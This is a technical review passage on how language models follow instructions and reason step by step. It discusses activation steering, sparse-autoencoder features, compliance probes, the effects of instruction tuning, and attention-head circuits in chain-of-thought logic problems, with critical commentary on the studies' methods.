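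### Why the first token is not enough

For the capital task, the probability of "Nairobi" is nearly all a researcher needs to measure. For JSON, an opening brace is a good start, but the response is valid only if the later braces and quotation marks match. A word limit depends on where the response stops, and a forbidden word can appear at any point. If $p_t$ is the chance that the model breaks a constraint at token $t$, having kept to it so far, the chance that it complies over $T$ tokens is

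$$P(\text{comply}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - p_t)$$

If each token had, say, a 0.5% chance of breaking the instruction, the first token would comply 99.5% of the time, but a 200-token response would comply only about 37% of the time. An intervention that improves the first token could therefore leave compliance over the whole response almost unchanged.

IFEval, a widely used test, scores the finished response instead. It contains 541 prompts that combine 25 kinds of instruction with various requests, and a program checks each response, for instance by searching for a keyword. This avoids subjective judgements about whether the model complied, but a useless response can still pass. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) also object in *How LLMs Follow Instructions* that the test separates the constraint from the request, so its labels may not reflect whether the response satisfies the whole prompt.

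### Turning an instruction into a vector

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) used IFEval to test whether a vector can make a model follow a constraint. It studied post-trained versions of Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

They wrote each request in two versions, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON. At a chosen layer, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. With $x_i$ for the activation without the instruction and $x_i^+$ for the activation with it, the direction for the instruction is

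$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^+ - x_i), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This is the difference-of-means method. Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to Messi or any other subject. The second step keeps the vector's direction and sets its length to one, so the researchers can choose the strength separately.

For format instructions, they chose a strength that brings the activation to its usual level when the instruction is present. If $\bar z$ is the average of $x_i^+ \cdot u$, they add $c\,u$ to a new activation $x'$, where

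$$c = \bar z - x' \cdot u$$

Suppose the average along the JSON direction is 12 when prompts ask for JSON, and a new prompt without that request measures 5. The method adds 7. If the activation already measures 12, it adds nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

Stolfo and colleagues made this adjustment at one layer but at every token, because models tend to drift from instructions as they write. They argue that the last prompt token contains information that governs the whole response. Their steering results do not establish this, because the intervention supplies the information again at every token. A better test would be to add the vector only at the last prompt token and see how long its effect lasts.

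### Format constraints

The vectors contained information about the instructions. When the researchers decoded them with the unembedding matrix, the JSON vector promoted opening braces and the word "JSON", and the lowercase vector promoted "lower" and "lowest". The vector for answering in Urdu promoted "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are associated with the language but would not put a response in Urdu.

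On 163 prompts about format, the models satisfied the constraint about 10% of the time when the instruction was absent. A model can comply by accident, for example by rewriting a sentence without using commas. Adding the steering vector without the instruction raised compliance to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt and no steering, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time, two to three times as often as with the vector alone.

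Steering was more useful as a supplement. Adding the vector when the instruction was already present noticeably improved two of the four models. However, these results are for a tuned method, since the researchers selected layers on separate validation prompts and applied no steering where none of the layers helped.

The average also loses details that vary between prompts. One IFEval instruction requires the response to end with a particular sentence, such as "Hope you agree with me". A vector averaged over many required endings cannot specify which one to use, and steering was unreliable for this instruction. When the instruction is in the prompt, attention heads can copy the exact sentence from it.

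### Length constraints

It would be impractical to compute a vector for every possible word or sentence limit, so Stolfo and colleagues built a general vector for conciseness from instructions such as "The answer should be brief". They then varied its strength. For a request to write a film plot involving a dream, a fist fight and a superpower, Phi-3 produced these lengths:

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
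|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

At the highest strength, the plot was a single sentence that still mentioned all three elements. Across 50 prompts without length instructions, stronger steering also tended to produce shorter responses.

The researchers next added limits of one to five sentences to 200 prompts. The conciseness vector at strength 20 increased compliance at every limit. This doesn't show that the vector helped the model count, because a vector that shortens every response makes any maximum easier to meet. Stolfo and colleagues also report positive results for longer responses and exact lengths, which would be harder to explain through brevity alone. For the maximum limits, a useful baseline would be to add "be brief" to the prompt alongside the sentence limit, since they built the vector from that information.

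### Words to include and words to avoid

For each required keyword, the researchers computed a vector from only 20 examples. Adding that vector made Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma model include the word more often, with or without the instruction in the prompt.

To keep a model from using a given word, Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer". Unexpectedly, the forbidden words ranked highly when they decoded these vectors, so adding the vectors would have made those words more likely. An instruction has to name a word to forbid it, and the average difference evidently preserved the word's identity more strongly than the negation.

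Subtracting the vector for including a word worked where exclusion vectors had failed. In one prompt about documentation in a software system, Phi-3 received the instruction "Do not use the word step" but still wrote "By following these steps". With the subtraction, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". The method reduced forbidden words with and without the written instruction, but this does not show that the model normally avoids words this way. The failure of the exclusion vectors shows that the activation difference an instruction produces need not cause the behaviour the instruction requests.

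### Combined constraints and the cost to quality

Phi-3 could respond to two steering vectors at once. The researchers paired a format constraint with a length constraint, and a lowercase constraint with a forbidden word. In each pairing, compliance with both constraints improved. They added the vectors at different layers because earlier attempts to merge vectors into one had been largely unsuccessful. They expected conflicting instructions to be more difficult, but did not test this.

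GPT-4o measured quality by writing five yes-or-no questions about each request, for example whether an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency explained its historical context. It then answered the questions for each response without seeing the extra constraint. Steering slightly lowered most models' scores when the constraint was already in the prompt. The drop was somewhat larger when the prompt left the constraint out, but comparable to the drop from adding the instruction in words. Some of the drop therefore comes from the constraint itself, since a three-sentence answer has less room for context. In a few cases, though, steering made the model repeat itself or write nonsense.

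Vectors from post-trained Gemma models also improved compliance in their base versions. In the smaller model, they worked better than vectors computed from the base model. Function vectors transfer from post-trained to base models in a similar way, but here the effect extends beyond one-word answers to the format and length of a response.

### Breaking an instruction into features

A difference-of-means vector is a mixture, and its decoded tokens give only a rough idea of its contents. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split instruction information into separate features. They tested the same two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on keyword inclusion, summarisation and translation. Summarisation and translation are tasks rather than constraints in the narrower sense, but the model still has to carry them out over many tokens.

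They began with six versions of each instruction in four languages, because a vector from one wording barely worked for another. For each feature, they measured how often it was inactive without the instruction and became active with it. If this happened on 640 of 800 prompts, the feature's score would be 0.8. They selected the features with the highest scores and, when steering, added each feature's direction at its usual strength:

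$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $z$ is the residual stream at the last token, $v_i$ is a feature's direction and $\alpha_i$ is its average activation when the instruction is present.

One feature in the smaller Gemma model responded to references to translation and the names of languages. Adding it alone never produced a successful French translation. Adding five features had almost no effect, while adding 15 worked best and adding 30 worked less well. He and colleagues conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts, but they acknowledge that sparse autoencoders can also split one concept into many features. The best number of features therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

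The labels are an imperfect guide to which features matter. The 13th feature promoted French words, and the 14th promoted "here" and "below", which might help a model introduce a translation. The 15th promoted fragments of computer code, which have no obvious connection with the task, yet performance peaked with 15 features. Removing features one at a time from this set would show which ones the intervention depends on.

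SAIF's success rate depends heavily on what counts as following the instruction. GPT-4o-mini gave a response "strict" credit if it followed the instruction completely and "loose" credit if it showed some understanding but failed to meet the requirements. IFEval also has a "loose" score, but a program calculates it. With 15 features, accuracy on French translation was about 25% strict and 70% loose. Loose credit can go to responses that a user who wanted a translation would consider failures. One such response mentioned a French translation but was garbled English except for the single word "En".

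He and colleagues describe the loose accuracy of steering as only slightly below that of prompting. In one comparison, steering had a loose accuracy of 64%, against 75% for the original model. Its strict score there was only 23%, so steering was much better at getting the model to refer to the task than at getting the model to perform it.

The SAIF features may show how an instruction affects the output at the end of the network without showing how the model interprets it. Steering worked best in the last layer, where loose accuracy was 64%. Accuracy fell to 33% one layer earlier, and steering in still earlier layers produced repetitive or irrelevant text. Almost nothing happens after the last layer except a rescaling and the conversion to logits, so adding features there directly makes certain next words more likely. Once the response contains some French, that text also makes more French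 likely. Function vectors, by contrast, lose most of their effect in late layers because they rely on later computation.

### Can a probe tell whether the model will comply?

Researchers have also used probes to find out whether a model's activations already distinguish compliance from failure. Rocchetti and Ferrara tested the idea of a general compliance signal. They report that Heo and colleagues had earlier identified an "instruction-following dimension" in a model's activations that predicts whether the model complies.

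Such a probe could generalise to new requests with the same constraint, or to constraints it wasn't trained on. For example, a probe trained on essays with a word limit might detect when a letter breaks its word limit, but not when a response isn't in JSON as requested. Only success on constraints outside its training data would suggest that the model has a general representation of compliance.

Rocchetti and Ferrara used nine constraints, ranging from an exact number of characters to the topic, sentiment and formality of a text. They trained specialist probes on one constraint at a time and general probes on all nine. The results below average accuracy over layers, token positions and types of probe. (The specialist averages are calculated from the paper's nine separate figures.)

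| Model | Average of nine specialist probes | General probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 75% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71% | 63% |

The specialist probes had an advantage of 4 to 8 percentage points. They were generally poor at recognising compliance with other constraints, with exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which was 78–87% accurate on sentiment and forbidden words. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate several linguistic skills and have no universal mechanism for checking constraints.

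The weak transfer supports this conclusion more strongly than the general probe's results do. The general probe did not lose on every constraint, since it outperformed the topic specialist in all three models. Even a good general probe could combine nine unrelated signals without finding a shared one, so transfer to a constraint absent from training is a more direct test.

The researchers also removed the information used by one specialist from the activations and measured how well another specialist still worked. With accuracy $a$ before removal and $a'$ after it, the normalised drop is

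$$\frac{a-a'}{a-0.5}$$

A fall from 90% to 70% would give 0.5, meaning that half of the accuracy above chance disappeared. Most pairs of constraints showed little dependence. Rocchetti and Ferrara call this a causal ablation, but they measured another probe's accuracy. This shows whether two probes rely on overlapping information, but not whether the model uses that information to write. To test that, the researchers would have to remove the information during generation and count the responses that break the constraint.

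### Planning before the response or checking during it

Probe accuracy was close to 50%, or chance, at the formatting tokens between the prompt and the response. It rose sharply to 85–95% when the response began and peaked at the token that marks the end. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models monitor constraints while writing rather than planning compliance in advance.

The design of the experiment weakens that inference. Some responses came from existing datasets, so the model was reading text it had not written. Suppose the data pair a prompt asking for a four-word sentence with both "The sky is blue" and "I love music". Before either response begins, the model has processed the same tokens and has the same activations, so no probe could predict which response comes next. To the extent that the data contain such pairs, a probe applied before the response can do no better than chance,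 and that result is not evidence about whether the model plans.

The high accuracy during the response may also have a simpler explanation. Once the text includes a brace, a formal phrase or a forbidden word, a probe can detect that text even if the model isn't checking whether it obeys the instruction. For character counts, forbidden words, JSON and word counts, accuracy exceeded 90% within the first layers, which is expected if the probe relied on simple properties of the words. In Qwen, some of the supposed compliance signals were stronger when the model generated text with no constraint than when it responded under one.

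Testing for planning requires responses that the model writes itself. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) argues that activations before generation can predict whether a model will succeed. The paper trains linear probes at the formatting tokens after an instruction and compares them with a baseline that uses only the prompt's word count. Longer prompts may contain harder requests, so a probe that only detects length could predict failure without finding any plan.

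### When two instructions conflict

If a service's developer tells the model to answer only in JSON and a user asks for ordinary prose, the model cannot satisfy both. Developers usually want an instruction hierarchy, in which some sources take priority over others. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses probes to study how these priorities appear inside models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

The activations at the last token of the prompt separated the two outcomes cleanly, and the best probe scored 0.97. A baseline that used only surface features of the prompt scored about 0.80, so most of the probe's advantage over guessing was achievable without examining activations. The paper rightly compares the probe with this baseline rather than with chance. It also treats the high accuracy as unsurprising, because a model that produces each outcome some of the time must encode the difference somewhere.

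The paper's methods illustrate why the best direction for prediction may not be the best for steering. One probe uses the difference between the two classes' average activations, as Stolfo and colleagues did. Another adjusts this difference for how much the activations vary within each class:

$$\theta_{\text{mean}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{adjusted}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class averages, and $\Sigma$ describes the variation within the classes. Suppose, for example, that the averages differ by 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If the variances are 4 and 0.25 and the axes vary independently, the first direction is (2, 1), but the adjusted direction is (0.5, 4). The adjusted probe relies mainly on the second axis because that axis separates the classes more reliably, even though the averages differ more along the first.

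Either direction might represent a consequence of the decision, or a feature of the prompt that accompanies it, rather than part of the mechanism that resolves the conflict. For conflicting instructions, a causal test would change the activation and check whether the model follows the other instruction more often than after a random change of the same size. Researchers should also compare the intervention with a plain sentence stating which instruction has priority.

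### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, makes models better at following requests. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA with its tuned version Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. (They are a different group from the one that studied price ranges in Alpaca.)

They began by estimating how much each prompt word affects each response word. The influence of prompt token $x_n$ on response token $y_m$ is the change in probability when $x_n$ is missing from the preceding text $Z_m$:

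$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_m \text{ without } x_n)$$

Running the model again without every word in turn would be slow, so they approximated the change with gradients. They then rescaled the scores for each response token and set low ones to zero, which left a list of scores $S_n$ for each prompt token. Their "importance density" is high when a prompt token influences many parts of the response:

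$$a_n = \frac{\sum_m S_{n,m}}{\left(\sum_m S_{n,m}^4\right)^{1/4}}$$

An instruction word that scores 8 on each of four response words has a density of about 2.8, while one that scores 8 on one word and zero on the other three has a density of 1. (These scores are invented.) The researchers marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and judged whether the response followed it. A factually wrong answer could count as following the instruction if it addressed the request.

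| Test set | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, instruction not followed | Vicuna, overall | LLaMA, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

On average, instruction words had a broader influence when Vicuna complied than when it did not, and a broader influence in Vicuna than in LLaMA. The groups overlap considerably, since individual densities within each group typically varied by about 0.5. The comparison also uses each model's own responses, so the difference could partly reflect what the models wrote. Still, an instruction can keep affecting word choice well into the response, and this comparison captures that effect while a first-token measure misses it.

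For attention heads, the researchers examined weights instead of activations. They listed the words that most strongly activated parts of a head's query and key weights, then paired words with related meanings. For 45 instruction verbs, such as "write", "create" and "classify", they checked whether each head had gained or lost pairs involving the verb after tuning. They did the same for about 3,000 common verbs as a comparison.

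In the first eight layers of the LLaMA models, an average of 66% of the heads that changed gained pairs for an instruction verb, compared with 50% for a common verb. For Mistral, the figures were 69% and 53%. Differences in later layers were not statistically significant. These results suggest that tuning makes early attention heads more sensitive to words that name a request. But they do not show which heads the model needs, because Wu and colleagues did not ablate them.

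Wu and colleagues analysed feedforward layers by finding the main directions in each layer's output weights, listing the words closest to each direction and having ChatGPT label the lists. The share of directions related to writing rose from 51.5% in LLaMA to 53.5% in Vicuna, and the share related to coding rose from 28.6% to 29.5%. Translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%, while the change for mathematics was not significant. The balance between word structure, grammar and meaning stayed about the same. They infer that tuning rotates existing knowledge towards user tasks. But the changes are small and depend on ChatGPT's labels.

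Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a different reason to think that much of the ability predates tuning. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, they trained base models on only one narrow task and then gave them general requests. In comparisons with a fully instruction-tuned model, the narrowly trained models won much more often than the base models did. They responded to requests outside their training task, whereas the base models often continued with more questions or formatting. The narrow training could not have taught each requested skill, so it probably made existing abilities easier to elicit. This fits the finding that OLMo-2 could already follow simple instructions before post-training strengthened its instruction vectors.

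### Keeping an instruction active in a long response

As a response grows, the instruction becomes a smaller part of the text that attention heads can attend to. This could contribute to instruction drift, a model's tendency to stop following a constraint as the response gets longer. Stolfo and colleagues proposed steering at every token as a remedy, but their main tests did not measure how compliance changed over a long response.

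The position of an instruction matters even in short prompts. In SAIF, the original model's accuracy was 75% when the instruction came after the sentence it applied to and 56% when it came before. Steering showed a similar difference, with loose accuracy of 64% and 47% respectively. Features related to the instruction were also stronger and more consistent when it came last. This may be because the instruction is then closer to the output, but the order also affects how the model can process the sentence. The model can use the instruction while processing the sentence only if the instruction comes first, which one might expect to help.

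Attention boosting would test the role of attention more directly. It multiplies the attention that new tokens pay to the instruction and then rescales all the weights so that they still sum to one. Suppose the instruction receives 2% of a head's attention late in a response. With a multiplier of 10, its new share is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.02}{10 \times 0.02 + 0.98} \approx 0.17$$

Boosting attention cannot replace a written instruction, because the model needs instruction tokens to attend to. Unlike an averaged vector, it can preserve details, such as the exact closing sentence that steering failed to reproduce. If boosting restored compliance late in a response, that would support the idea that lack of attention causes drift. Researchers should compare boosting with unboosted prompting and with repeating the instruction near the point where the model begins to ignore it. Repetition also makes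 the instruction easier to retrieve, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

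## What have circuit methods found in chain-of-thought answers?

Researchers have examined reasoning traces one word at a time, mostly on invented logic problems with worked examples in the prompt. They have found many attention heads that copy words from the question or the trace, much as induction heads copy from a list of examples. They have also found some heads that affect which fact or rule the model uses next. These results may not extend far to ordinary reasoning, because the logic problems do not involve calculation or knowledge of the world.

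### Why written steps add computation

A transformer with 32 layers can perform at most 32 layers of sequential work before it picks a token. Attention does not get around this limit, because a head in layer 20 can read earlier tokens' activations from layer 19 but not from layer 30. If an intermediate result first appears at layer 30 and the problem requires several more operations on it, the model has too few layers left to perform them.

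Writing the result down removes the limit. The chosen token enters at the bottom of the network, so all 32 layers can work on it in the next pass. With $L$ layers and a trace of $T$ tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from about $L$ to about $L \times T$. When a model answers the Mombasa question directly, it must identify Kenya early enough to leave layers for retrieving Nairobi. If it has already written "Kenya", later passes can use the word from the first layer onward. However, each token carries little information, at most about 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000.

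Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, trace this idea to Nye and colleagues (2021), who found that transformers reasoned better when they could write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad". *How to think step-by-step* also cites Feng and colleagues (2023), who proved that a transformer of fixed depth cannot answer arithmetic problems directly unless it becomes impractically large as the problems get longer, but can solve them by writing out the steps.

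The proof concerns what such a network could compute with suitable weights, so it does not show that a trained language model uses its steps this way. Some of the benefit may come from elsewhere. Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that models also improved when they gave the explanation after the answer. Forward passes after the answer cannot have helped to compute it, so the explanations must have helped in another way, perhaps by making the task clearer.

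### Direct answers and their shortcuts

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied what a model can do without written steps. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network from scratch on chains of addition and subtraction, such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", and required it to give the value of c immediately. The training problems had up to five steps. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so every number was a single token.

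When the training problems always listed the equations in the order of calculation, the network reached 100% accuracy on new problems of up to five steps, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Activation patching suggested that it computed each intermediate result at the end of an equation and used it in deeper layers at the next equation. The researchers then changed numbers in the first two equations while keeping the second result the same, for instance by replacing "a=4+6, d=a+5" with "a=4+1, d=a+10". Patching had little effect from the third equation onwards, as expected if the network passes on only the result. The network failed completely when the researchers restricted attention to the current equation, and recovered quickly once it could attend to the previous one.

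A model can therefore chain steps within a single pass, up to the limit set by its layers. But this ability depended on the fixed order of the equations in the training data. When Lin and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, and success depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable. The table shows the accuracy of the network trained on shuffled equations when it was tested on problems with equations in order. Other orders gave similar results.

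| Equations that subtract a variable | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |

Lin and colleagues attribute this pattern to a shortcut. For "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", a model can ignore the variables and chain the numbers with their signs: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. If the second equation is "b=3−a", this shortcut fails because the numbers that make up a must change sign: c = 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1. The accuracy of the network trained on ordered equations hardly varied with the number of subtracted variables, so the arithmetic itself was not too hard for a network of this size.

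Large models from 2024 showed a similar weakness when they had to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both later equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems that subtracted no variables. This fits the shortcut explanation, but the researchers examined only these models' answers, not their internals. Newer models may do better.

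Even the network trained on shuffled equations solved two-step problems perfectly. If it could write down each intermediate value, it would only have to solve short problems it can already handle. This is another reason, besides the extra depth, to expect written steps to help.

### Showing the steps or only asking for them

Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting by giving models worked examples that include the steps. Kojima and colleagues (2022) obtained steps without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The resulting traces can look alike, but the mechanisms may differ. Worked examples show how long a step should be, how it begins and how to introduce the answer, so a model can copy the format from its prompt. A model given only the phrase has to use a format it learned in training.

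Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, offer a theory of the version with examples. They treat a worked trace as a division of the task into $K$ subtasks and prove an upper limit on the model's error $\ell$ for a new prompt $z$. In simplified form, it is

$$\ell(z) \le \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} O\left(e^{L_k^2}\right) \cdot \varepsilon_k$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the model's worst error on prompts for subtask $k$ from pretraining. $L_k$ measures how sharply the error can change with small changes to the prompt, and is large when the examples leave the subtask ambiguous. The theory suggests that steps help when each one is familiar and the examples define it clearly. But reducing the maximum possible error does not guarantee a lower actual error, so the formula alone cannot show when chain-of-thought prompting will work.

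The circuits researchers have described for written reasoning traces come from prompts with examples. Dutta and colleagues put six examples in each prompt and added "Let us think step by step" after every question, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the phrase. They expect the mechanisms to be more complex when a prompt contains the phrase but no examples.

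### Patching one word of a fixed trace

Most circuit methods need a single token to measure, while a trace contains dozens. The usual solution is to prepare a correct trace in advance and cut it off just before a word of interest, so the model only has to supply that word. With $S$ for the examples, $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the trace, the researcher measures

$$p(y_t \mid S, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

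for one value of $t$ at a time. Ablation and patching then work just as they do when the answer is "Nairobi". The researcher repeats the experiment at each important word and compares the results.

This procedure measures the damage at each point in a trace but not how errors spread or whether the model corrects them, so it misses much of what distinguishes a trace from a series of short answers. If an ablation makes the model write the wrong second word, an ordinary run would continue from that mistake, but in the experiment the model predicts the third word from an error-free trace. To study these effects, researchers have to let the model regenerate the rest of the trace after the ablation.

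### "Max is a lempus"

Dutta and colleagues used this method on Llama-2 7B, in what they believe was the first mechanistic study of chain-of-thought reasoning. They took their problems from PrOntoQA, a dataset that uses invented categories. In one problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model must decide whether Max is bright. The model cannot have memorised facts about tumpuses, so the researchers expected feedforward layers to matter less and concentrated on attention heads.

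The correct trace has five sentences. Each requires two choices, which gives ten subtasks.

| Sentence in the trace | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus | "Max" (decision) | "lempus" (copying) |
| Lempuses are tumpuses | "Lempuses" (decision) | "tumpuses" (copying) |
| Max is a tumpus | "Max" (decision) | "tumpus" (inference) |
| Tumpuses are bright | "Tumpuses" (decision) | "bright" (copying) |
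| Max is bright | "Max" (decision) | "bright" (inference) |

Decisions determine which statement comes next. Copying completes a statement that is already in the question. Inference combines two statements, such as "Max is a lempus" and "Lempuses are tumpuses", into a third. Dutta and colleagues call this inductive reasoning, although it is deductive and is not what an induction head does.

Llama-2 7B produced a completely correct trace and answer for only 35.9% of these problems. The researchers evaluated their ablations on inputs that the full model handled correctly, so the circuits describe what the model does when it succeeds.

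To score a head for inference, they replaced the outputs of all heads at one token with averages, then restored that head alone. Let $D_{\text{all}}$ be the difference between the model's original predictions and its predictions with every head replaced, and $D_{\text{restored}}$ the difference that remains after restoring one head. (They measured both as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The score is

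$$\mu = \frac{D_{\text{all}} - D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

averaged over three tokens in the statements. They scored heads for decisions with a similar patching method, but scored heads for copying only by how much attention they paid to the word that the model had to copy.

### Shared heads

Most of the important heads mattered for deciding, copying and inferring alike, although Dutta and colleagues had expected a separate circuit for each. The heads they had selected for inference worked on all ten subtasks, and fewer of them were needed than of the heads selected for deciding or copying. The researchers suggest that inference already includes the simpler operations, because a model has to link related words, find the right one and copy it.

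The averages they used may also have contributed to the overlap. They computed these separately for each subtask, from traces in the same format about false but familiar categories, such as vertebrates that are carnivores. These averages retain whatever the heads contribute to the format and to the position in the trace. The ablation therefore mainly removes information about which categories the problem mentions, and all ten subtasks need that information. As a result, it could have missed heads that distinguish a decision from an inference.

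The circuit was also large. Depending on the subtask, the researchers could remove 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads and keep 88% to 100% of its accuracy at that point. This leaves 35% to 54% of the heads, compared with 18% in the circuit for "Mary and John". The researchers did not compare this with removing the same number of heads at random, which matters because many heads may be dispensable on almost any task, as Bansal and colleagues' results for OPT-66B suggest.

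Small losses at each word can also add up over a whole trace. Multiplying the accuracies at the ten points gives 59%. If errors were independent, about four in ten traces that the full model completes correctly would contain at least one mistake. (This calculation is not from the paper.)

Removing heads especially affected the first "Max", where the model has little to indicate which statement should come first, and "tumpus", the first real inference. It affected the final "bright" less, perhaps because the question already contains "Max is bright".

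### Parallel pathways and the middle of the network

To find out where each word comes from, Dutta and colleagues applied the logit lens to individual heads and identified those whose output decoded to the correct word. They then decoded the information at the tokens these heads attended to most and looked for the earlier heads that had written it. They repeated this until they reached the first layer or the first token.

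In one problem, the trace read "Stella is impus. Impus is jompus. Stella is" and the next word was "jompus". Three heads wrote that word into the residual stream at the last token. The model collected the word from two places at once, with four heads attending to "jompus" in the question and four attending to it in the trace.

In the early sentences of the trace, the words had to come from the question because the trace did not yet contain them. Inference steps had pathways from the trace as well, and "tumpus" had the most. Some heads also collected a matching word from the worked examples, where it had played a different role. These misleading pathways became less common as the trace progressed.

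Self-repair would require several pathways for the same word, so the researchers left them all active. Their analysis therefore shows that the model can get "jompus" from the trace, but not how much its choice depends on the trace. A more direct test would change the word in the trace but not in the question, then measure which version the model follows.

The researchers also report a change in function around layer 16, halfway through the network. All heads whose output decoded to the answer were at or after this layer. Heads in the second half were also more likely to promote words that followed the current token somewhere in the prompt. Because the words were invented, the model could only have got these pairings from the prompt. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the first half moves information between related words and the second half uses it to write the answer.

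Two of the three pieces of evidence for this division come from the logit lens, which may have missed heads before layer 16 that already carry the answer. The third comes from probes that classified pairs of words as related, negatively related ("Wumpuses are not red") or unrelated. These probes were most accurate at layers 10–15. But linear probes failed and only larger nonlinear ones succeeded, so the probes may have computed some of the relations themselves. Related words also appeared in the same sentence and unrelated words in different ones, so a probe might have detected their positions instead of a logical relation.

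The probes' highest accuracy was about the same with no worked examples as with four. If the probes did detect relations between categories, the model does not need examples to link these words.

### Choosing the next deduction

In the Max problem, each step leads naturally to the next. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) tested models on problems where several rules could apply at once. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each problem listed facts such as "V is true" and rules such as "If V then F". Worked examples showed traces in a compact code. Each line gave the facts established so far, the one or two selected from them, a rule that those facts satisfied and the resulting new fact.

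Most tokens in these traces were easy to predict. The correct token received a probability below 0.8 mainly at three points: selecting a fact, deciding whether to add a second one, and selecting a rule. The researchers looked for the heads responsible at each point, using pairs of prompts that differed in one relevant detail. In one pair, they replaced the fact Q with K, so the next step should use a different fact.

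Like Todd and colleagues, they scored heads by patching their outputs from clean prompts into corrupted ones. Patching at the changed words identified heads that read the fact or rule, and patching at the token just before the choice identified heads that helped make it.

Another kind of pair kept the problem the same but changed the search strategy in the worked examples. Breadth-first search works through known facts in the order they were established, while depth-first search continues from the newest fact. The two strategies can require different facts at the next step, so this comparison isolates heads that transfer a strategy from the examples, which is a more complex kind of task information than "name the capital".

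In all four models, reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than the heads that made choices. The choices also followed a similar order. Heads that matched facts to rule conditions came first, then heads for the search strategy, and then heads that selected the fact and the rule. Rule selection depended on very few heads. In Llama, restoring a single head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points. The largest effects in the Qwen models were above 12 points.

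Nguyen and colleagues then ablated the most important heads, about 3% of each model's total. The share of correct steps fell from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama to almost zero. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. Accuracy also fell on two established logic benchmarks. Phi-4 dropped to 44.6% on PrOntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three, both slightly worse than guessing. The models still wrote traces in the right format, but the steps no longer made sense.

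This is better causal evidence than Dutta and colleagues had. The comparison with random heads is fair, and the ablation removed far fewer heads. It also stayed in place while the models wrote their own traces, so it captured how mistakes accumulate, which a fixed trace does not. However, the researchers used zero ablation, so some of the collapse could come from unfamiliar inputs. Zeroing random heads only partly controls for this, because the selected heads may normally have larger outputs.

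The heads were not specific to deduction either. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing the heads for one kind of choice reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, but removing all three groups reduced it substantially more. Some of these heads may perform general functions, such as finding a relevant earlier statement, that are useful well beyond logic problems. The paper's introduction describes the drop in MMLU accuracy as only slight, which is more favourable than these results.

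### The same kind of logic without a trace

A study of direct answers helps separate what is specific to written steps from what models do with any logic problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately. The problems covered 11 logical rules and required one or two steps.

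The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with averages, one layer at a time. The facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the final question in late layers. This order held in all four models and when the formula came before the facts. Patching showed that information gathers at the last token of each part, such as the word "False" at the end of a fact or the closing bracket of the formula.

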